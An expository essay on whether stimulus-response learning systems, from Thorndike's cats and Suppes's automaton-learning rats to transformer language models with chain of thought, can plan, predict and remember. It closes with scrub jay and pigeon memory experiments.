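# Whether stimulus-response learning systems can plan, foresee and hypothesise

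## What stimulus-response learning is and what thinking is said to add

Stimulus-response learning strengthens or weakens the tendency to give a certain response to a certain stimulus, depending on what follows the response. The standard example comes from the late 1890s, when the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats, one at a time, in wooden puzzle boxes with food outside. In one of the easier boxes, the door opened when the cat clawed at a loop near the front. A cat new to the box squeezed at gaps, bit the bars and clawed at anything within reach, for eight or ten minutes if need be, until a stray movement caught the loop. Thorndike then put it back and timed it again. One cat took 160 seconds to escape on its first trial, then 30, 90 and 60. In each of the last eight of its 24 trials, it took no more than 10 seconds.

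A cat can learn to escape through an act that has nothing to do with opening a door. Thorndike built another box with no mechanism for the cat to work, and let the cat out whenever it happened to lick itself. Before long, the cats began licking themselves as soon as he put them in. Over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with a flick or two of the tongue.

Thorndike drew the law of effect from cases like these and set it out in 1911. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it recurs, while those followed by discomfort lose some of their connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Thorndike defined a satisfying state purely by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to keep. The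 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* calls the law of effect the first canonical psychological law of associationist learning. Associative learning is broader than stimulus-response learning because it also includes learned links between one stimulus and another, such as the link between a bell and food in Ivan Pavlov's dogs.

A modern version of the law is a line of arithmetic. In the form that *Deterministic response strategies in a trial-and-error learning task* uses as a baseline, the learner stores a number q for each pairing of a stimulus with a response. Every q starts at zero. After each attempt the new q is

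- (1 − α)q + α if the response succeeded,
- (1 − α)q − α if it failed.

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one outcome moves the number. The learner then picks its next response at random, giving each response a chance proportional to exp(q/τ); the smaller τ is, the more closely it sticks to the strongest response. Suppose a simulated cat has only two responses to the inside of the box, and set both α and τ to 0.5:

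| Attempt | Response | Door | q for squeezing | q for clawing the loop | Chance of clawing next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | squeezes | stays shut | −0.5 | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | claws | opens | −0.5 | 0.5 | 88% |
| 3 | claws | opens | −0.5 | 0.75 | 92% |
| 4 | claws | opens | −0.5 | 0.875 | 94% |

Neither number includes the information that the loop works the door or that there is food outside. Such a number is usually called a cached value. It stores how good an action has proved, but not what the action leads to. In the task for which the paper uses the rule, each response is correct for exactly one of four stimuli, so a person who has found the right response to one stimulus could rule it out for the other three. The rule cannot do this because it changes the number for each pairing separately, so a success with one stimulus leaves the numbers for the other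 three unchanged.

### A model of the world, or control over associations

Thorndike held that the law of effect and repetition together account for all learning, including human reasoning. In his view, reasoning differs from habit only in that the response is connected to one feature of a scene, such as the triangularity of a shape, regardless of what else the scene contains. Others disagreed early on, including the psychologist Edward Tolman, who thought that rats learn what leads to what. Two later books give the fullest accounts of what thinking might add, but they differ on what that is.

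In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) started from prediction. He described how an engineer designing a bridge translates the external situation into words or numbers, reasons from these to further words or numbers, and translates the result back into something external. The engineer ends up with roughly the knowledge he would have gained by building a bridge haphazardly and waiting to see whether it fell down. Craik thought machines already did the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, adds up oscillations of different frequencies so that its output follows the level of the tide at a given place, though it looks nothing like the sea. Craik defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter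 at the time.

Craik proposed that brains contain such models. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, choose the best, and react to situations before they arise. It can make some of its trials on the model, with less effort and no risk of injury, whereas Thorndike's cat made all of its trials in the real box.

Craik treated models as compatible with association. He suggested that reasoning, the middle step, might consist of neural patterns in the brain exciting one another "as in 'association'". He cared most that the pattern of excitation should parallel the pattern of outside events. He also thought animals had a limited form of the ability, enough to represent a danger before it comes. He offered all this as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence for it scanty.

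Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-born computer scientist, instead distinguished thinking from learning by control over association. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), he described evolution as a series of steps, at each of which a new mechanism takes control of what had been the highest activity so far. Learning gave animals control over their reflexes, and he summarised the next step as "control of associating = thinking". An animal associates two things only if they occur together in its experience, usually many times, so its environment determines which associations it forms. A human being can connect things that have never occurred together. For example, someone who needs to drive a nail but has no hammer can see a bronze bust of Napoleon, imagine hammering with it, and then do so.

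Turchin held that animals do have models of the world. He defined knowledge, in animals as in people, as the presence of a model in the brain, and he took the way a dog catches a piece of sugar as evidence of foresight. He illustrated what animals lack with the example of a dog at a fence. The dog knows that it can drag a bench about, and it knows that it can get over the fence by jumping onto a bench that somebody has put there. But unless someone has trained it to, it will not use this knowledge to fetch the bench itself, because it cannot picture the bench beside the fence as a goal.

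He gave an abstract version too. Suppose an animal knows which situations it can reach in one step from which others, and the action for each step:

- from A: B, C or D
- from B: E or F
- from D: G, H, I or J
- from H: B or C
- from I: B, C or Z

If an animal is in situation A and needs to get to Z, but no single step leads there, then on Turchin's account it does nothing or tries its actions in no particular order. A human being imagines taking several steps in a row, which adds new sequences to the list of steps learned from the environment. The first sequences, A→B→E and A→B→F, don't help, but eventually the person finds A→D→I→Z. A mechanism in the head produces these additions.

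A very short computer program can search a list of five lines for a route, so control of associating, in this sense at least, is a mechanism like any other. Turchin also proposed that most of the arbitrary associations come to nothing and only the few useful ones are reinforced. This is much like the law of effect operating one level up, and close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called generate-and-test. An animal could also learn the right route without any search. If reaching Z is rewarding, I becomes attractive after a few successes, then D, until the animal goes from A to D out of habit. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) proposes a model of animal learning that works through this kind of chaining. Chaining, unlike search, requires practice on the route, so an animal's first trip is better evidence of which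 one it uses than its fiftieth.

### Working definitions

Five capacities are in question. The definitions below are stipulations, narrow enough to test, and none of them mentions consciousness.

- *Remembering* is holding information about a particular past event or state that is no longer present, and using it.
- *Predicting* is being in an internal state that carries information about what will come next, before it comes.
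- *Imagining* is representing a situation that is neither present nor simply expected to follow from the present one.
- *Planning* is forming possible sequences of future actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result.
- *Hypothesising* is holding a conjecture, testing it, and giving it up if it fails.

The simulated cat's value of 0.875 combines the effects of three successes but does not record them individually, so it does not count as remembering. If the loop stopped working, the value would fall and the clawing would gradually stop, but the cat would not have tested and rejected a conjecture.

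### How engineers train neural networks

The same questions now arise about artificial neural networks. A network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a set of numbers that encode an image, a board position or a piece of text. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. The weights start random, and training changes them a little at a time.

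In training by reward, the outputs are probabilities for the possible actions. A program draws an action from these probabilities, carries it out and records the reward that follows. In the simplest version it then changes every weight by

α × (reward − expected reward) × (slope of the log-probability of that action with respect to the weight).

If the reward was better than expected, the action becomes more likely in that situation; if it was worse, less likely. This is recognisably the law of effect. Unlike the two-number cat, though, a network has no separate entry for each pairing of situation and action. Each weight affects the response to many situations, so one success also changes the response to situations the system has never met, sometimes helpfully and sometimes not.

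Judgements of how far this kind of training can go depend partly on which parts of a system are counted as associative. *Social learning through associative processes* answers the complaint that associative learning is "mindless" by pointing to associative systems that have reached human-level play in chess and Go. It adds that these systems also had sophisticated perceptual processing and "other algorithmic elements". In AlphaGo, the best-known Go program of the period, one of those elements was an explicit search through future moves, which Craik and Turchin thought was the kind of process that had to be added. AlphaGo's victories are therefore little evidence of what its associative part could do alone.

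Language models start with a different kind of training. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that did come, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 10% and about 0.7 for 50%. The training program adjusts the network's weights to lower this penalty over an enormous quantity of text. At this stage the model takes no actions and earns no rewards, so its training is more like that of Pavlov's dogs, which learned that one stimulus follows another, than that of the cat. For models in everyday use, developers usually then add training by reward, using people's ratings or automatic checks on answers.

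Once training stops, a network's weights stay fixed, and it is an input-output system in the sense that the same input gives the same output probabilities. Such a mapping from what a system has observed, and sometimes a stated goal, to what it does next is called a policy. However, a language model's output becomes part of its next input, so it responds at each step to what it has already written, and some other networks carry an internal state from one moment to the next. More importantly, calling a network an input-output system doesn't specify what happens between input and output. Kelvin's tide predictor only turns settings into tide levels, yet Craik considered it a textbook example of a model.

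### The learning rule and the trained system

Most of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish the learning rule, which is the procedure that changes a system, from the trained system that results. The reward rule above does not look ahead, since it works on an action already taken and a reward already received, but a network shaped by it may still be able to. If working out consequences earns more reward than reacting on sight, and the network has the capacity for the computation, the rule will favour weights that carry it out. Natural selection similarly produced animals with foresight despite having none itself. Craik thought it more illuminating to explain the growth of "symbolising power" by its survival value than by the physics of the nervous system.

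The reverse mismatch is also possible. Engineers can use a planning program to choose good moves and then train a network to copy them. Although planning went into its training, the network may only react.

Philosophers have made the same point about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no reason in principle why a given type of learning should produce only one type of mental structure. A child whose father makes dinner every time he comes home may end up with a bare link, so that the thought of father being home sets off the thought of dinner. The same history may instead leave the child with a proposition, that if father is home then dinner will come soon.

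Turchin's argument looks weaker in this light. He moves from a premise about the learning rule, that the environment imposes an animal's associations, to a conclusion about the trained system, that the animal cannot combine them for itself. This step assumes that learning produces a list of associations and nothing that operates on the list. That is true of the simulated cat, whose whole mind is two numbers. Whether it is true of a network with many layers is an open question, and knowing that the network learned only from reward, or only predicts the next word, does not settle it. The possibility that such a network contains a planner is not evidence that it does. A collection of good reactions often earns the same reward and is easier to find through training.

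Researchers use two main tools, probes and interventions, to test what a network represents internally. Suppose a network steers a simulated animal through a maze, and a researcher suspects that it keeps track of whether a distant door is open. The researcher records the network's internal activity at many moments, labels each recording "open" or "closed", and trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activity. If the probe does well on new recordings, and better than the same classifier trained on the raw input or on an untrained network's activity, then the activity carries the information in an accessible form. The network might still not use that information, so the researcher also changes the internal activity from the "open" pattern to the "closed" one while leaving the input alone. If the animal then takes the other route, and random changes of the same size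 have no such effect, this is much stronger evidence than the probe result alone that the network keeps track of the door and uses that information.

### What "can be said to" might mean

Whether a stimulus-response system "can be said to" plan or predict could be a question about its behaviour, its workings or what those words mean. An old dispute over cats shows how these questions differ. In the 1880s the naturalist George Romanes collected reports of cats that opened latched doors, and he concluded that such cats have a definite idea of how a door works mechanically. Thorndike built a box with a thumb latch and put eight cats in it. All eight pressed the thumb piece at some point while struggling, five got out, and three eventually went straight for the latch as soon as he put them in.

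Thorndike's three cats behaved as if they understood latches, as much as Romanes's did. Such behaviour is easy to produce, and it is often all that a user of a system cares about.

Whether the cats have the mechanism, an inner representation of the latch that they consult before acting, is a separate question. Thorndike's result does not prove that Romanes's cats lacked it, but it shows that the behaviour can arise without it, so the anecdotes lose most of their value as evidence. Distinguishing the two cases requires either a situation where the mechanism and the habit would produce different behaviour or an examination of the animal's internal workings.

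People can agree on every fact about a mechanism and still disagree about whether words like "hypothesis" and "thinking" properly apply to it. The encyclopedia distinguishes an associative link between "green" and "toucan", which only means that one idea tends to call up the other, from the thought that a particular toucan is green, which is about a bird and can be false. Anyone who holds that a hypothesis must be something that can be false will not call a bare link a hypothesis, however well it guides behaviour. Craik was willing to say that a tide machine predicts, and he wrote of "the thinking of animals". Turchin credited dogs with foresight and a model of their surroundings, but kept the word "thinking" for human beings.

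## What learned links between stimuli and responses can compute

In the 1960s many linguists and psychologists thought stimulus-response learning was too weak in principle to produce complex behaviour, such as forming a sentence or a plan, no matter how much training was given. Noam Chomsky had begun this criticism in 1959 with his review of B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*. The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram developed it a year later in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*.

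Miller and his co-authors proposed replacing the reflex with a loop called test-operate-test-exit, or TOTE. Someone driving in a nail tests whether the head sticks up, hammers if it does, tests again, and leaves the loop once the head is flush. Hammering can itself consist of two smaller loops, one for lifting the hammer and one for bringing it down. They described a plan as a hierarchy of such loops. To carry out a plan, a person has to keep track of which loop is running, which a list of reflexes seemed unable to do.

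The philosopher Patrick Suppes complained that two of the critics' main books contained neither theorems nor data, and he set out to prove the critics wrong. In *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata*, Suppes (1969) worked with a finite automaton, an abstract machine that is always in one of a finite number of states. It reads symbols one at a time, and a table gives the next state for every combination of current state and symbol. It starts in a fixed state and accepts a string of symbols if reading the string leaves it in a state marked as final. The automaton is connected if every state can be reached from the starting state by reading some string.

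Suppes proved that for every connected finite automaton there is a stimulus-response model that "asymptotically becomes isomorphic to it". This means that, as training continues, the probability approaches 1 that the model has the same transition table as the automaton, with stimuli in place of symbols and responses in place of states. A TOTE hierarchy is a finite diagram of boxes and arrows, and a finite automaton can represent any such diagram. Suppes therefore drew the corollary that any TOTE hierarchy, as formalised by Miller and Chomsky, is isomorphic to some stimulus-response model at asymptote.

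The corollary is about carrying out a plan that already exists. Planning, in the sense defined earlier, is another matter.

### Four links that track a whole maze

Suppes illustrated the idea with a rat in a maze that has a black or a white card at every choice point. The trainer reinforces one turn for each combination of the rat's last turn and the card now showing:

| Last turn | Card | Turn the trainer reinforces |
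|---|---|---|
| left | black | left |
| left | white | right |
| right | black | right |
| right | white | left |

The rat should repeat its last turn when it sees a black card and switch when it sees a white one. If it starts from a left turn and has learned the correct turn for all four combinations of card and last turn, it turns left whenever it has seen an even number of white cards and right whenever it has seen an odd number, however long the maze is. Its last turn therefore records whether the number of white cards so far is even or odd.

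Links from cards to turns cannot produce this. If the trainer reinforces a right turn at a white card, the rat will turn right at the next white card too, where left is correct. Reinforcement for left then flips the link, so the rat's next turn is correct and the one after that is wrong. On a run of white cards, the rat chooses correctly only every second time, however long the training lasts.

Suppes solved this by treating the animal's last response as part of the next stimulus. The rat links a turn to the pair "last turn left, card white" rather than to the card alone.

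His proof starts with a rat that has none of the four links and guesses. Whenever a pair comes up, the trainer reinforces the correct turn, and the link forms with some fixed probability *c*. The trainer never reinforces a wrong turn, so the rat never loses a link. Any missing pair keeps coming up, because a short series of cards leads to any given state, every card has some chance of appearing on every trial, and a rat without a link has some chance of guessing each turn. In the long run the rat therefore learns every pair with probability 1. For a rough idea of the speed, suppose that each trial presents one of the four pairs at random and that *c* is 0.2. The probability that a given pair is still unlearned after *n* trials is then 0.95ⁿ, and the chance that any of the four is missing after 100 trials is about 2%.

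Suppes's colleagues disagreed about whether rats could learn the task, but pigeons can. He reported that Phoebe Diebold and Ebbe Ebbesen had trained two pigeons to behave as two-state automata, in sequences of several hundred responses with well under 1% errors. The experimenters gave each bird an external stimulus that stood for its last response, so it had much less to remember. The result therefore shows that a pigeon can learn links to pairs, but it is poor evidence that a pigeon can remember the state.

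In these terms, Pavlovian conditioning is an automaton with one symbol and one state. Ordinary discrimination training has several symbols, but the entries in its table don't depend on the state. Suppes thought psychologists had mistaken the narrowness of these experiments for a limit of the theory.

### Hidden conditions, hidden states and weaker rewards

Michael Arbib, a mathematician who worked on automata and brains, published an objection in the same year, much of which concerned size. A hierarchy of eight components with four states each has 4⁸, or 65,536, states, and Arbib doubted that an animal would have time to learn the links for so many. He also feared that carrying the full state of a plan as well as signals from the outside world would overload an animal's input channels.

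Suppes answered in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies* (1969). He wrote that a record of the last response need not come from outside the organism, since earlier theorists had already allowed for stimulus traces and mediating responses inside it. He also wrote that nobody had proved that any particular mental task needs a large automaton. He had analysed column addition and found that two states were enough, "carry" and "no carry", and he conjectured that other tasks would also need fewer states than people expected. He added that a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, needs only seven states. This comparison gives his conjecture little support, because a Turing machine keeps its working notes on an unlimited tape.

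Arbib's worry about learning time seems stronger than Suppes allowed, at least for Suppes's own model. With 65,536 states and only two stimuli, there are 131,072 pairs, and nothing the animal learns about one pair carries over to another. A neural network may need far less practice because each of its weights affects many situations.

Arbib replied that the theorem holds only under conditions that his own paper had made explicit, and he accepted the TOTE corollary only for simple hierarchies that meet them. He also teased stimulus-response theorists for avoiding a handful of internal states by introducing an enormous number of conditioning states. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because the rat doesn't have to learn each conditioning state separately. Suppes counted 64 for the two-state task, but they are the possible combinations of which links exist and what the animal last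 did. The rat has four links to learn, plus one for the signal that starts a run.

The philosopher R. J. Nelson found a deeper limitation. In Suppes's construction every internal state is also a response, so an observer can read the state off the behaviour. Nelson (1975), in *Behaviorism, finite automata, and stimulus response theory*, argued that such models can represent acceptors, which only sort strings into accepted and rejected, but not transducers in general. A transducer's output is separate from its state, and it need not start in a known state. Nelson had claimed in "Behaviorism Is False" (1969) that some automata cannot be described without referring to internal states, and the 1975 paper reconciled this claim with Suppes's theorem. He added that for some automata, predicting the next output requires either the machine's complete history or indirect evidence about its present state.

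Column addition shows the problem. A pupil adding 47 and 15 starts with 7 + 5, writes 2 and carries 1. A pupil adding 41 and 11 starts with 1 + 1, writes 2 and carries nothing. Both then look at a 4 above a 1. The stimulus and the last visible response are the same for both pupils, but the first should write 6 and the second 5. No set of links from the last written digit and the present column can get both sums right. The pupil needs something unwritten, perhaps a silent "carry one", to keep track of whether there is a carry.

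Suppes (1975), in *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism*, agreed with Nelson and accepted unobserved, implicit responses. He thought the main limit of his theorem was its assumption that the trainer indicates the correct response after each response the learner makes. Teachers often say only that an answer is wrong, and they cannot indicate the correct response to replace one they cannot observe. Suppes and his former student William Rottmayer worked out a version for this weaker feedback. The learner makes a series of implicit responses, answers yes or no, and hears whether the answer was correct. If it was, each new stimulus along the way may become linked to the response the learner made to it. If it was not, existing links along the way may dissolve.

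Under these rules, for any set of displays that a finite automaton can recognise, some stimulus-response model comes to match the automaton's performance. This result is weaker than the original because the model need only give the same answers as the automaton, without having the same internal table. Learning can also go wrong for a while, since a lucky answer may strengthen wrong steps, which then persist until a later failure removes them. In *Learning Theory for Probabilistic Automata and Register Machines*, Suppes judged that the asymptotic theory was "in reasonable shape", but an asymptotic theory does not guarantee that learning finishes within an animal's lifetime.

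Suppes also remarked that whether to call the implicit responses "responses" or "internal states" is a matter of terminology. Accepting this abandons most of what classical behaviourists wanted to defend, but it also refutes the claim that stimulus-response systems are too weak in principle. The theorem applies even to a program that plans by searching Turchin's five-line list for a route from A to Z. Such a program needs only a bounded amount of memory, so it is a finite automaton, and some set of learned links can reproduce it. Under the original theorem, though, the trainer would have to reinforce every step of the search, and would therefore already need the planner's table. With yes-or-no feedback, the trainer doesn't need the table but has no guarantee that the resulting system will perform a search.

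### A machine that looks up its side of a conversation

Different internal workings can give the same answers, so good answers may not show much about what produced them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block took this idea to its extreme. He attacked a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. That definition descends from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

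Block imagined a machine whose programmers had stored every typed conversation of up to an hour in which the second party's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. This is a very pure stimulus-response system, in which the stimulus is the whole conversation so far. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers had done all the thinking beforehand.

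Such a table soon becomes too large to build. If the judge can send only two symbols, as in the maze with black and white cards, each step doubles the number of possible histories. After 300 steps there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Suppes's rat responds correctly to all these histories with four links, because it treats all histories with an even number of white cards alike, and likewise all those with an odd number.

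For English the numbers are much larger. Block assumed, arbitrarily by his own admission, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's test uses about 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. If the machine has one fixed reply for each situation, only the judge's 50 or so sentences can vary independently, and the number falls to 10⁷⁵⁰.

None of this troubled Block, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible machine that has the capacity without the intelligence is enough to refute it. He considered repairing the claim by requiring that the system avoid an exponential explosion of search, an idea suggested by the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence. But he pointed out that anyone who adds this requirement has conceded that the internal process matters.

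The computer scientist Drew McDermott probably gave the best reply, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). Programmers often speed up a program by working out results in advance and storing them. McDermott imagined applying such transformations automatically to a computational model of a human mind until only a table is left, so that no person would have to think up the replies. He argued that if the original model had thoughts, we should be willing to grant them to the optimised version too, and that it is a mistake to look only at the trivial program that searches the table. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

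McDermott's argument has some force for a word as loose as "intelligent", but less for planning. Whoever or whatever filled in the table may have compared the consequences of possible replies, but the machine does not do this when it looks up a line. Similarly, a traveller who reads a route off a card that somebody else wrote is not planning the route.

Block's case shows that behaviour alone, over a test of any fixed length, cannot logically establish how a system works. But nobody will encounter his machine in practice, and a system of ordinary size that copes with a vast range of long histories must treat many of them as alike. Its competence is therefore evidence of some internal economy, but doesn't show which kind, and some kinds are simple. Block himself mentioned tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such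 as "father" and returning stock questions. He suspected that a modest table combined with such tricks might do as well in the test as most people would, so a good conversation is not enough to rule out such a hybrid.

### One pass of a transformer, and what written steps add

Today's language models are mostly transformers, in which each position in a text gathers information from earlier positions and passes the result up through a fixed number of layers. A transformer with 100 layers goes through the same 100 stages whether the input has ten words or ten thousand. Suppes's rat, by contrast, takes one step per card, so a longer maze gives it more steps.

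Theorists have asked what this fixed depth rules out. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results tend to place a single pass inside a class of problems called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their gates can count how many of their inputs are on and the number of gates grows only polynomially with input length. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) describes constant-depth transformers as less powerful than finite state machines under realistic assumptions. It lists parity, the rat's task of telling odd from even, among the tasks that such transformers cannot do.

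The details depend on how one idealises the transformer. A version in which each attention step can pick out only single positions cannot compute parity, but parity lies within TC⁰ because gates that count can compute it. The standard example for the more generous version is a harder task, which is to follow a long list of instructions for swapping pairs among five cups on a table. A finite automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement of the cups, can do this. Computer scientists believe, though they have not proved it, that no circuit in TC⁰ can do so for lists of every length. Even so, calling transformers less powerful than finite automata is a little too strong, since a transformer can report whether most of the cards in a maze were white, and no finite automaton can do that for mazes of every length.

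These limits apply to a single pass. They loosen when a language model writes out intermediate steps, which is called chain of thought. In Le and colleagues' definition, a transformer that outputs *T*(*x*) after the text *x* takes *x* followed by *T*(*x*) as its next input. This is Suppes's device of counting the last response as part of the next stimulus. A transformer that writes "left" or "right" after each card needs only its last word and the next card to choose the next word, so the same four links are enough. The proofs surveyed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* rely on this method, in which the written text holds the state of a finite automaton or the contents of a Turing machine's tape.

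A transformer can compute more when it writes out more intermediate steps. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length brings modest gains. A number proportional to the length itself is enough to recognise every language that a finite automaton can. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that, with polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine.

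Le and colleagues proved a finer result, the first hierarchy theorem for chain of thought. For any reasonable step budget *r*(*n*) that is at least the input length *n*, and any ε above zero, there are problems that transformers can solve in *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) steps but not in *r*(*n*). For example, there is a problem that transformers can solve in *n*^1.01 steps but not in any fixed multiple of *n* steps.

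The proof starts from earlier work showing that Turing machines and transformers that write out their steps can simulate each other with limited slowdown. Turing machines were already known to solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. Translating that result between the two models gives a crude separation, in which transformers can solve more problems with *t*⁹ steps than with *t*. Le and colleagues then sharpen it by padding inputs with blank symbols. If two neighbouring budgets had equal power, padding would show that the next pair up did too, and repeating the argument would eventually contradict the crude result. The method does not work for budgets shorter than the input, and the theorem concerns idealised transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text.

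Theorists know more about classes of problems than about particular ones. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) notes that the minimum number of written steps is known for few concrete problems. It credits Pablo Barceló and colleagues with one exact result, for a single-layer decoder with the restrictive kind of attention. For that decoder, the minimum equals the problem's rank, a measure of how heavily a decision tree for the problem has to branch.

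Experiments support this, though the clearest figures are old. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 test in which researchers trained a model with 6 billion weights on school mathematics problems. It solved 20.6% of them when it wrote out intermediate steps and 5.2% when it had to answer directly. The paper also cites results for Codex, an early code-writing model, whose success rate on chained text operations fell by a factor of two to three with each additional operation. Larger models may well manage more operations in one pass. The theorems limit how the number of operations can grow with the input while the depth stays fixed, but they do not set a particular number.

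A transformer with enough layers could therefore, in principle, search a map as small as Turchin's in a single pass. Computer scientists believe that deciding whether a route exists through an arbitrarily large map of one-way steps lies outside TC⁰, so no fixed number of layers should be enough for every such map. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps could do the search, because an ordinary computer can do it in polynomial time. Like Suppes's theorem, these results show that a suitable system exists. Training was also guaranteed to produce Suppes's system eventually, but there is no comparable guarantee for transformers, so whether language models plan within a single pass has to be measured.

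## What such systems remember

The simulated cat keeps an effect of its past attempts but no list of them. A simpler cat might store only the average of its outcomes, counting +1 for an escape and −1 for a failure. After three escapes and one failure, the average is 0.5 whichever attempt failed. The earlier rule, with α at 0.5, gives recent attempts more weight, so the value is 0.8125 if the failure came first and −0.0625 if it came last. Someone who knew the exact value and the number of attempts could work out the whole sequence. The cat cannot, because it uses the value only to choose its next response. Each new attempt also halves the effect of the older ones, so the difference that an escape rather than a failure makes to the value shrinks from 1 to about 0.001 after ten more attempts.

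A number like this is a changed disposition, whereas a record keeps information about a particular event in a form the system can retrieve for a use not foreseen at the time. In *Episodic memory in animals?*, the psychologist Thomas Zentall (2025) makes a similar distinction using the example of a rat that learned yesterday to press a lever. The rat may know that pressing brings food without remembering that it ever pressed. Psychologists call memory for experienced events episodic. Because a rat can't report what remembering feels like, they look in animals for "episodic-like" memory, which they define by behaviour.

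### Scrub jays and the age of a cache

Scrub jays hide food and come back for it, and they prefer wax worms, which rot, to peanuts, which keep. Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, let one group of birds learn that worms are still good after 4 hours but inedible after 124. Each bird then hid one food in one half of a sand-filled tray and, 120 hours later, the other food in the other half. It returned 4 hours later, when its worms were either 4 or 124 hours old. Every trial used a new tray with a different arrangement of Lego bricks around it. On the test trials the experimenters removed all the food and put in fresh sand, so the birds could not see or smell where the food had been.

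When the worms were 4 hours old, 80% of these birds searched the worm side first. When the worms were 124 hours old, all of them tried the peanut side first. A second group served as a control for the possibility that jays forget worms faster than nuts. Its birds always found fresh worms, and all of them searched the worm side first after both intervals.

The associative reply is that time since caching can serve as a stimulus. A jay could learn to dig for "worms, recent" and leave "worms, long ago", much as Suppes's rat learned its turns for pairs of card and last turn. The birds had plenty of practice and reason to expect the test. *Why might animals remember?*, a review of such work, reports that jays can also learn the opposite rule, searching for worms after a long interval but not a short one, as they should if age is a cue like any other. But it also reports that jays change where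 they search when they discover that other food of the same kind has decayed at an unexpected rate, which they could not do if their response were fixed at caching.

The reply explains how a jay uses the age of a cache, but not how the jay has this information. The bird hid worms in that half of that tray only once, and days later its behaviour still depends on what it hid, where, and roughly how long ago. This meets the earlier definition of remembering. The memory need not include anything like a date, since a trace that fades at a steady rate would also indicate the cache's age. In one simple version of this idea, the birds go by the trays' relative familiarity. According to *Time in mind*, a later experiment ruled out this version by letting jays cache the worms either 120 hours before the peanuts or 120 hours after them.

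Critics also pointed out that a bird with only two places to look will try the peanuts whenever its memory of the worms has faded. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, therefore used four trays, two of which the birds could not cache in. Only four of the eleven jays completed both tests. After 4 hours all four went first to the worm tray, which would happen by chance once in 256 times. After 76 hours one went first to the nut tray, one to the worm tray and two to trays where they had hidden nothing, much as the fading account predicts. Over the full 20 minutes the birds' searches shifted towards the nuts on average, but chance could easily produce a shift of that size (p = 0.27). Delay did significantly affect which tray the birds preferred on one of many measures, targeted pokes of the beak. Worsfold and colleagues think the data add confidence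 to the earlier findings. That seems generous with only four birds, and the case still rests mainly on the older experiments.

### Questions the animal did not expect

An animal that knows which test is coming can immediately turn what it sees into a plan, such as "go left later", and remember only the plan. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* therefore lists flexibility among the criteria, meaning that the animal must store the information without tying it to a future use. Researchers can test for this by probing the animal's memory of something that did not matter when it happened.

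Zentall and his colleague Rebecca Singer first trained pigeons to indicate which side they had just pecked. A bird pecked a white light on the left or the right, then a triangle in the middle, and then chose between red and green. Red was rewarded if the first peck had been on the left, and green if it had been on the right. In a separate task, the birds learned to choose vertical lines after a yellow light and horizontal lines after a blue one, regardless of which side the lines appeared on. Then, on surprise trials, the triangle and the two colours followed the choice of lines. The pigeons correctly indicated the side they had just pecked over 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were correct over 62% of the time in a version where a peck in the middle was already routine and so did not signal that the test was coming.

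In another experiment, pigeons had to indicate whether they had just been fed. They were right on over 66% of surprise trials, and on over 80% when food followed a pattern that normally meant no food, or did not follow one that normally meant food.

Zentall considers an associative explanation unlikely because the surprise trials were new to the birds. But Suppes's idea of counting the last response as part of the next stimulus seems to provide one. If a peck on the left leaves a trace for a few seconds, and the first task has linked that trace to red, the same link will work after the second task. In the feeding experiment, the birds had already learned to link food to red. The pigeons did retain something they had no reason to retain, but only briefly, and they may not have had to retrieve anything from memory. *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* identifies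 the short delay as a weakness of nearly all such tasks.

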